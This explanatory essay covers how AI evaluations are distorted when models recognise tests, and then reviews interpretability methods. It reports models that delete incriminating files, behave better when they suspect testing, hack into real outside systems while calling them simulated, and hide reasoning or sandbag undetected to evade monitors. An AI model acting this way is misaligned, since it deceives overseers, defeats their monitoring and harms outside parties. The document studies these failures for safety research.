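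METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

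The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The most damaging point is the doubt about whether Anthropic's assessment would detect a more dangerous model. If the assessment would probably have given much the same result for such a model, it was not a severe test in Mayo's sense, and its good result is weak evidence that the tested model is safe.

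Limited capability is a sounder reason for reassurance, but it won't last. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims are, until a more capable version replaces it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, already relied partly on this reason. Since then, the models have improved enough that some tests no longer show their limits. The security blog's commentary notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have "saturated," meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow and that its models recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

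## What changes when the system recognizes the test?

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early example from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus guessed during a retrieval task that someone had inserted part of the text "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention." Evaluation awareness distorts test results only if the model also acts on it. A model may behave better because it treats the situation as a check on its conduct, or worse because it treats the consequences as unreal.

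### Asking, reading and probing

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to Li and colleagues, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

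Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for how well they worked on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model separately, because a fixed set understated some models' scores by as much as 0.08. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The scores are probably slightly too high, because they include the fifth of the transcripts that the researchers used to choose the questions. They also can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores, which come from different transcripts.

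These studies partly measure how judges react to the model that wrote a transcript, which is separate from awareness of testing. Li and colleagues had six models rate real coding sessions produced by those same six models. About 11 percent of the variation in the ratings depended on which model had written the transcript, and every judge found the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. If one model wrote most of the real transcripts in a collection, a judge could therefore seem good or bad at spotting tests when it was only reacting to that model's style.

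Li and colleagues treat the answers as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes the model answers honestly, which neither their study nor earlier ones checked.

Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions testing on its own, in its chain of thought or its answers. This gives a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test, since it may do so without mentioning it. The two measures can give different results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety document for that model, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute. An early version of the model brought up testing in 16.6 percent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked it to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well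 as earlier models.

The third method is to train a probe on the model's activations. This requires white-box access, but evaluators don't need to question the model or read its written reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that a simple probe could separate tests from real use in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 also largely distinguish the two, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

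### What recognition does to a clean record

Suppose that a model recognizes a share *r* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at a rate *p* when it suspects nothing, the evaluator will observe a rate of

*q* = (1 − *r*)*p*, so *p* = *q* / (1 − *r*)

By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.1 percent on *q*. If the model recognized 95 percent of the tests, only the other 150 runs could have revealed a failure, so the upper bound on *p* is 2 percent. In ten million uses, that would allow 200,000 failures instead of 10,000.

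| Share of tests recognized | Highest failure rate allowed by 3,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 95% | 2% | 60,000 |
| 99% | 10% | 300,000 |
| All | No limit | No number is enough |

The evaluator doesn't know *r* and can't get it from the scores obtained by asking models. A model that called every transcript a test would have an *r* of 1 even if it couldn't tell tests from use. In Li and colleagues' study of coding sessions, models labeled real work as a test about half the time, though the question itself may have suggested the idea.

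Such mistakes matter, because a model that takes real work for a test may act in real work as it does in tests. Call the share of real tasks it mistakes for tests *f*, and let *a* be its failure rate whenever it thinks it is in a test, rightly or wrongly. The test then shows a rate of *ra* + (1 − *r*)*p*, while users experience *fa* + (1 − *f*)*p*. Subtracting one from the other gives

test rate − real rate = (*r* − *f*)(*a* − *p*)

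The test is therefore accurate if the model can't tell tests from use (*r* = *f*) or if its behavior doesn't depend on the difference (*a* = *p*). When a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, *a* is below *p* and the test makes it look safer than it is. The formula treats recognition as all or nothing and leaves out every other difference between test and use, but it separates two quantities that evaluators have to study in different ways. Sorting transcripts measures something like *r* − *f*. To learn about *a* − *p*, researchers have to change the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

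### The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one test before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which, working as an agent, it could do something unethical for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none, but it said it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time. Even if it had never said so, zero failures in 100 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. If only the 20 or so runs without such a remark were informative, that upper limit would be about 15 percent.

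The researchers then used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. They chose 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to testing or unreality. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content." The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described a scenario as fictional and the second described it as real. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, and subtracting some of them also made it start to misbehave. For most directions, the misbehavior rate stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 percent. The highest rate was 8 to 9 percent.

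In one scenario, the model had been sharing a company's techniques with students, and a compliance scan was about to reveal it. Normally, the model refused to delete the files and promised to be open about what it had done. After the researchers suppressed an internal direction that distinguished testing from conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The normal response had not mentioned a test, so awareness of being tested may affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it.

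The evidence supports only part of the conclusion that the test had measured awareness instead of alignment and that the model's real rate was 8 percent. The 8 or 9 percent is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to get the largest visible effect without making the output incoherent. With 100 prompts, the margin of error runs from about 4 to 16 percent. More typical results were a few percent or zero.

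### Whether steering reveals or disturbs

Subtracting a direction from a model's activations at every word is a crude intervention, and the misbehavior could come from damage to the model. Anthropic's researchers raised this possibility about the deleted files, because the steered model deleted them without the written deliberation that usually accompanies misconduct in such scenarios.

To check, the researchers steered the model with ten random features from the same autoencoder, at the same strength as the ten they had chosen. The random features reduced talk of testing less than the chosen ones did, and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that an arbitrary disturbance of the same strength would not have had the effect. It is weaker evidence about the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not match their strength to that of the random features.

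The random features also can't show what a chosen direction represents. If a direction combined awareness of testing with ethical restraint, subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the features referred to good or bad behavior. A model also needs some suspicion in real work, so suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might make it more trusting in general. That would fit the longer simulated conversations, where the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue bad goals of its own.

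The effect of steering varied with the test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model's responses mentioned testing every time and the model never misbehaved, while steering produced one or a few failures. On a test about financial crimes, the unsteered model's responses mentioned testing only 10 percent of the time, and steering produced no failures. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to steering and in some cases did worse than Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training had improved both the model's conduct and its ability to spot tests.

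Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering. It collected ten responses to each of the 100 prompts from the earlier version and excluded those that mentioned testing. Among the rest, the activity of four features related to awareness predicted which responses would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. Awareness therefore seems to have played some part in the model's behavior without steering, though it explained little of the variation. Awareness can also influence behavior without a plan to deceive. As the researchers point out, recognizing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

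The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, used behavioral evidence to argue that awareness was not the main reason for the improvement. Some test cases were so ordinary that the model could have met them in real use, and it improved on those too. In the formula, *r* equals *f* for such cases, so awareness can't distort the result. But results on ordinary cases are weak evidence about the rare, extreme ones that the 100 scenarios imitated.

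Researchers could judge steering better if they knew in advance how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work in which Hua and his colleagues trained models to act differently under evaluation. If suppressing awareness during a test makes such a model behave as it was trained to behave in real use, the method works for that model. It might still fail on a model whose awareness developed without such training.

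Steering did not make every test reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, recognized one set of scenarios as a test so often that Anthropic chose not to publish the full results. The scenarios involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Willison quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the test to represent behavior in real situations of that kind.

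### Taking the real world for a test

The opposite error, mistaking a real situation for a test, is more dangerous because the harm is real. In four incidents during security exercises, Claude models broke into outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. In July 2026, when Anthropic knew of only three of the incidents, it called them closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its September assessment, conceding that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was the models' own statements.

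The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. To find out how clear the contrary evidence was, researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled them as real only about 1 percent of the time.

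The researchers also edited the transcript and reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan. Stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model went outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time with or without the stronger evidence, so what it wrote about its surroundings was a poor guide to what it would do. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22 percent of reruns.

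A false belief that the target wasn't real can't explain all the incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but misjudged its permission, assuming that the exercise included the company. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference in reruns, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from 69 to 23 percent, and a firmer instruction cut it to zero.

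Anthropic also examined the models' activations. One of its tools, a natural language autoencoder, describes in ordinary English what a set of activations represents. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 steps, but at 44 of them (19 percent) the description indicated that the environment was real. Another tool found slightly more signs of words such as "perhaps" at these points than in comparable text. Some descriptions referred to the model building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these descriptions may only have summarized the text.

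Anthropic called this evidence inconclusive and weakly suggestive, partly because the autoencoder's output can be made up. The case against the July explanation came mostly from behavioral experiments, in which researchers edited the model's input and compared its behavior. The study of the model's internals supported the same conclusion and gave a hint that the model had stronger doubts than it expressed.

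When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. If a model behaves worse in tests that it recognizes, *a* is above *p*, and the test overstates the failure rate in use unless the model often mistakes use for a test. For example, if *a* is 30 percent, *p* is 1 percent and *f* is 5 percent, users would see a failure rate of about 2.5 percent, and more than half of those failures would occur because the model mistook use for a test. A simulation that the model correctly identifies can't show how often it would make that mistake.

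Training may encourage the mistake. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. However, the company found no single cause for Mythos 5's behavior, and its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

A model's account of its situation can also mislead monitors. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident through one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

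Other changes make written reasoning less informative even when it contains no bad arguments. For example, monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. The score on OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent, according to the news site Forkast. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so the decline probably doesn't come only from Astra writing less.

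When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, which may limit the danger to tasks that need little reasoning. The experiments don't show whether Astra tends to do these things without instruction, and it broke fewer safety and security restrictions than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. But an evaluator who judges test awareness by what a model writes could now miss more of it, which makes those good results harder to interpret.

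Anthropic's models show a similar problem. *Overview*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that in about 29 percent of audit transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Probes found further cases in which it was aware of graders but did not write about them. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* covers a test in which models could continue work that undermined safety research. In the runs where they did, the written reasoning did not match the actions 65 percent of the time for Mythos Preview, compared with 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, also showed significant awareness of evaluation that it did not always put into words.

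The trend isn't uniform, since Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing much more often than earlier models did. But when a model mentions testing less often, evaluators can't conclude that it is less aware of being tested unless they also have evidence from questions or probes.

### More realistic tests

Behavioral evaluators can make tests harder to recognize, which reduces *r*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added a filter that rejected some of the implausible messages its automated auditor had written. The model's scores for evaluation awareness were about 25 percent higher without the filter, but they were still well above zero with it. In the later simulations of the security incidents, another language model wrote the messages from supposed humans, and they read that way, which may have revealed the test.

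Test cases can also come from real use. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks were real, the result is better evidence about ordinary coding work than a test built from contrived temptations would be. But a company's staff may ask for different things than its customers do, and a model seldom has the chance to do something catastrophic in ordinary work. The number of flags also depends on what the monitor detects.

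Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 to take a real conversation, remove the assistant's last reply and have the new model write its own. The earlier replies still come from another model. To test whether this affects how test-like the conversation appears, Li and colleagues removed and rewrote up to nine of the final messages. However many they replaced, the identity of the original model still accounted for 8 to 11 percent of the variation. They recommend using, where possible, conversations from the same model family as the one being tested. In their study, though, even those conversations came from public sources and may not resemble the traffic a company receives.

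Developers can also compare tests with supervised early use. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic let its staff work with early versions and had another model review about 10 percent of the actions in its coding tool. It found no more concerning behavior than with earlier models, and no significant disagreement with the test results on most of the dimensions it studied. Supervised use checks the left side of the formula directly, without measuring awareness, but only for faults common enough to appear in a short trial.

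Another remedy the formula allows is to train models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test. Anthropic continued training an intermediate version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting boundaries, some of which rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. This version averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The scores come from 12 simulated scenarios, so they too depend on how the model behaves when it may recognize a test.

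## How does mechanistic study explain a model, and how is the explanation checked?

To explain a behavior mechanistically, researchers identify the parts of a network that produce it and work out what each part computes. They then change some of those parts and see whether the behavior changes as they predicted. The first difficulty is choosing the parts, because a network's most obvious units, its neurons, often don't correspond to recognizable concepts.

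### Neurons and superposition

Today's language models are transformers, networks that break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these lists and adds to them. One part of a layer, the attention heads, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, the MLP, works on each token separately, and its units are called neurons. A neuron computes a number, its activation, from the token's list. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the list.

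Early researchers interpreted a neuron by collecting the inputs that activated it most strongly. Some neurons responded to one recognizable thing, but others were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The most famous of these, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how interpretable neurons were in a small language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

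The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents features as directions in the space of its activations, and represents more features than that space has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01 (1/√*n*), on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1.

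Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose that a network stores three features as arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart:

*d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *d*<sub>2</sub> = (−1/2, √3/2), *d*<sub>3</sub> = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring how far they point along each arrow gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a later layer can recover the right values by setting the negatives to zero. But if the first two features are active together, the activations add up to (1/2, √3/2), and the measurement for each of those features is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, with few active at once. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons. The first number in the pair changes when any of the three features is active, so a researcher who studied that number alone would find three unrelated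 causes.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store its features this way, researchers have to find the directions without knowing how many there are or what they represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. It turns the activations *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *f*, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

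*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, written *d*<sub>i</sub>, is the direction of one feature, and the rebuilt activations *x̂* are a weighted sum of these directions plus an offset. In a common version, training minimizes

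loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>‖*d*<sub>i</sub>‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them. This penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The penalty also distorts the result. For a single feature of true strength *a* and estimated strength *f*, with a direction of length 1, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature of strength 1 is estimated at 0.8, and any feature weaker than 0.2 is estimated at 0. The rebuilt activations therefore differ from the real ones, and an explanation in terms of features leaves out whatever the model does with the difference.

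A related tool, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it is given. This lets researchers follow a computation through the MLP. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transcoder with the same kind of loss as a sparse autoencoder. It had 4,096 features, while the model's activations were lists of only 256 numbers. Sparse autoencoders also work on much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used them to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model.

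Researchers usually label a feature by reading the text that activates it, and the label is only a hypothesis. One note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that two features can be active on the same prompt while only one affects the output. The features also depend on the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues list known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start.

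### Probes, steering and circuits

A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, whereas a probe starts from a concept that the researcher has chosen. To build a probe for deception, for example, the researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive answers and fits a logistic regression to them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*·*x* + *b*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is deceptive, and the weights *w* form a direction in the activations. Breiman's data modelers used the same method on hepatitis patients, with blood tests in place of activations.

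Steering adds a direction *v* to the activations while the model runs:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α suppresses it. The direction can come from a probe, from a column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, or from the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Researchers can also remove a direction *w* of length 1 by subtracting (*w*·*x*)*w*. This is one way to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. If the output does not change, the model was probably not relying on that information in that form.

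To explain a whole computation, researchers look for a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network that contains at least one path from input to output. A full explanation also includes what the circuit's components compute. In an image model that recognizes rectangles, for instance, some components might detect edges, others right angles, and a last one might check that there are four right angles.

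Researchers can test a mechanistic explanation by removing a component to see whether the behavior disappears, which tests whether the component is necessary. They can also run the circuit without the rest of the network to test whether it is sufficient. The circuit's error is then the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's.

A more demanding test swaps activations between two inputs. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one component holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the model on 1 + 2 + 3 but replaces that component's activation with the one from 4 + 5 + 6. If the researcher is right, the model should answer 12, which is 9 from the second problem plus 3 from the first. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct.

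Nobody can yet test every component of a large language model in this way, so researchers often explain the model's behavior on one prompt at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku with circuit tracing, which graphs how features influenced one another on a particular prompt.

### How a stated harmful intent changed a model's answers

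A smaller study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), shows the process from start to finish. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions it was given. The researchers then added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, and the model got only 62 right (48.1 percent).

This behavioral result is compatible with at least three mechanisms. The harmful context might change which answer the model represents as correct. The model might select the correct answer and then switch to the other one at a late stage. Or something might interfere with the selection.

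The researchers tested the first possibility with a feature that normally marks the correct answer. The harmful sentence weakened this feature, but in 93 percent of cases the feature was still more active on the correct answer than on the incorrect one. The model therefore usually still represented the correct answer.

The other two possibilities depend on how attention heads work. A head computes a vector called a query from the current token and a vector called a key from each earlier token. The product of the two, *q*·*k*, is the attention score, and the head copies most of its information from the tokens with the highest scores. Because features contribute to both vectors, researchers can divide the score into contributions from pairs of features:

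*q*·*k* = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub>·*k*<sub>j</sub>

On ordinary questions, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer contributes to the query in certain attention heads, and the correct-answer feature contributes to the key. Together they raise the correct answer's attention score. After a harmful sentence, the same heads often attended more to the incorrect answer. This counts against a late switch to the incorrect answer, because that answer was already ahead at this step.

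Another pair of features lowered the scores. One was active on harmful phrases. The other, which the researchers called "refuse and redirect," was normally active when the model detected harm in a request and offered an alternative. The product for this pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. When the researchers suppressed the refuse-and-redirect feature by steering, accuracy rose to 93 percent. They got the same result by suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads.

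This intervention is good evidence that the feature causes most of the errors on these questions, and that it acts through those heads. A probe could have shown only that the model still represented the right answer. The mechanism also makes it less likely that the model reasons its way to a plan to withhold information. The two answers had similar attention scores, and an accuracy of 48.1 percent is about what guessing would give. But accuracy alone can't rule out deliberate withholding, since a model that withheld half of the answers on purpose would score about the same.

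The explanation is incomplete. The model still answered about nine questions wrong after steering. If harm features lower the correct answer's attention score, suppressing the harm feature on that answer should also restore accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening the feature on the incorrect answer worked better and raised accuracy to 81 percent, although the researchers had to steer more layers, starting earlier in the network. They suggested that the model may assess harm through many features across many layers. The part of the activations that their features did not capture also interacted with the refuse-and-redirect feature in ways they could not fully describe.

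Goel and colleagues found the feature and tested it on the same 129 questions, though Breiman would have asked for new ones. But they also found signs of a similar mechanism when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice. They don't know where the mechanism came from. The base model, the version before Anthropic's further training, scored 100 percent even with the harmful sentences, so the further training either created the mechanism or extended it to these questions. The researchers asked readers to treat the results like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

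### Several explanations for one network

Suppressing the feature had nearly the predicted effect, but another explanation might have passed the same test. Méloux and colleagues examined this problem in networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

One example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. It could work out "A or B" and "A and B," then answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. It could also work out "A without B" and "B without A," then answer 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate steps.

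The researchers tried both of the usual ways to find an explanation. Starting with circuits, they found many that reproduced the network's behavior without error, and for any one of these circuits they found several valid accounts of what its neurons computed. Starting with algorithms, they tested only two candidates, and the network implemented both perfectly, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. Each algorithm also fit in several different places in the network. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can determine it uniquely, and by these tests the explanation of even this tiny network was not identifiable.

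*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and three co-authors, cites evidence of similar problems in larger networks, which matters because networks with a few neurons might be a poor guide to language models. Researchers sometimes remove a component of a language model and see no change in its behavior, because other components compensate. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present and each would be enough alone.

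Suppose a network's input is 0 or 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing one neuron changes nothing, so a researcher who removes them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. A circuit with either neuron alone reproduces the behavior perfectly, and the two circuits are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between them. But the researcher can set the input to 0 and force the first neuron to 1. The output changes to 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only the second neuron. Doing the same with the second neuron rules out the explanation that uses only the first, so the right explanation includes both.

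Méloux and his co-authors separate two versions of this problem. In the first, which they call underspecification, the data allow many fitted models, as in Breiman's Rashomon effect. It mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders, which researchers fit to activations much as statisticians fit models to data on patients. Researchers can reduce it by accepting only certain kinds of explanation, such as simple ones. The second, overdetermination, is a property of the network itself, so more observation will not remove it, and researchers need different interventions to reveal it.

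Researchers who study a model's mechanisms can run experiments that Breiman couldn't. In his hepatitis data, either ascites or albumin could replace the other as a predictor, and he couldn't change a patient's albumin while holding the ascites fixed to see which one mattered. A researcher can change any neuron in a model while holding another fixed. But it is hard to know which interventions to try, because a large model has far too many combinations of components to test them all.

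### Explanations of untrained networks

The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Activity in some parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for how many would pass the test by chance.

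*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods all gave plausible explanations of untrained neural networks, which have random weights and have learned nothing. For example, a probe can tell positive film reviews from negative ones by reading the activations of an untrained language model. This works because the words of a review carry its sentiment, and random layers scramble that information without destroying it.

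The paper's first remedy is to apply the same method to many random versions of the network and count how often it does as well as on the trained one. With *B* random networks, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a result at the 5 percent level, since the smallest possible *p* is then 1/21, or 0.048. Researchers don't need to train these networks, so the test takes little compute.

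Méloux and his co-authors tried the test on three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The third probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small model called Pythia. The model's representations of the words before any layer had processed them explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. The figure fell to about 38 percent after random layers had processed them. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

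A failed test means that the probe's accuracy is not evidence that training taught the model to compute the information, though the model may still contain it. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for that claim, much as 50 percent would have been the wrong baseline for predicting survival among Breiman's hepatitis patients, most of whom survived.

The simplest form of this criticism doesn't apply to the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because an untrained model couldn't answer the questions, so steering would have no accuracy to restore. The study's weakness is that suppressing a different feature might have worked equally well. Anthropic's test-awareness experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also steered with random features to check for this, but Goel and colleagues report no such comparison.

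### Explanations as estimates

Comparing a method with random networks removes only the crudest errors, as Méloux and his co-authors acknowledge. Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would choose a set of questions about the network, such as what it will output if they force a certain activation to zero. They would also decide which kinds of explanation to allow and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation *e* is then its average error over the questions *q*:

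*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer predicted from *e*)

Familiar measures are special cases. For a circuit, the questions are about what happens when researchers remove everything outside it. If the questions are instead about what happens when researchers swap activations, 1 − *L* is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the lowest error is still high, no explanation of the allowed kind fits the network. If several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method found. Rudin similarly proposed measuring a variable's importance in statistical models across all the good models for a dataset.

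The formula doesn't specify which questions to ask, so a researcher could choose ones that favor a preferred explanation. The proposal would expose this but not prevent it. Asking fewer questions can't make an explanation more certain, because removing a question never reduces the number of explanations that fit perfectly.

Some researchers object that a network carries out one particular algorithm, even if tests can't identify which one. The paper accepts that this may be true, but argues that anyone looking for the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. Others, such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi, would choose among explanations by simplicity and similar virtues. This rules out some explanations, but Méloux and colleagues still found many incompatible circuits after selecting for both accuracy and small size. A third view is that only usefulness matters. If suppressing a feature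 reliably makes a model safer, an engineer may not care whether suppressing another feature would have done the same. Even then, the engineer needs controls and fresh test cases to check that the effect is real and will hold on new inputs.

### Known mechanisms and interference weights

Researchers can also check a method by trying it on a network whose mechanism they already know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with Anthropic's circuit-tracing method. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses a toy network to study a problem that arises in moving from explaining single prompts to explaining a whole model.

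The problem follows from superposition. To describe how one feature affects another in general, researchers compute a "virtual weight" between them:

virtual weight = *d*<sub>i</sub> · *u*<sub>j</sub>

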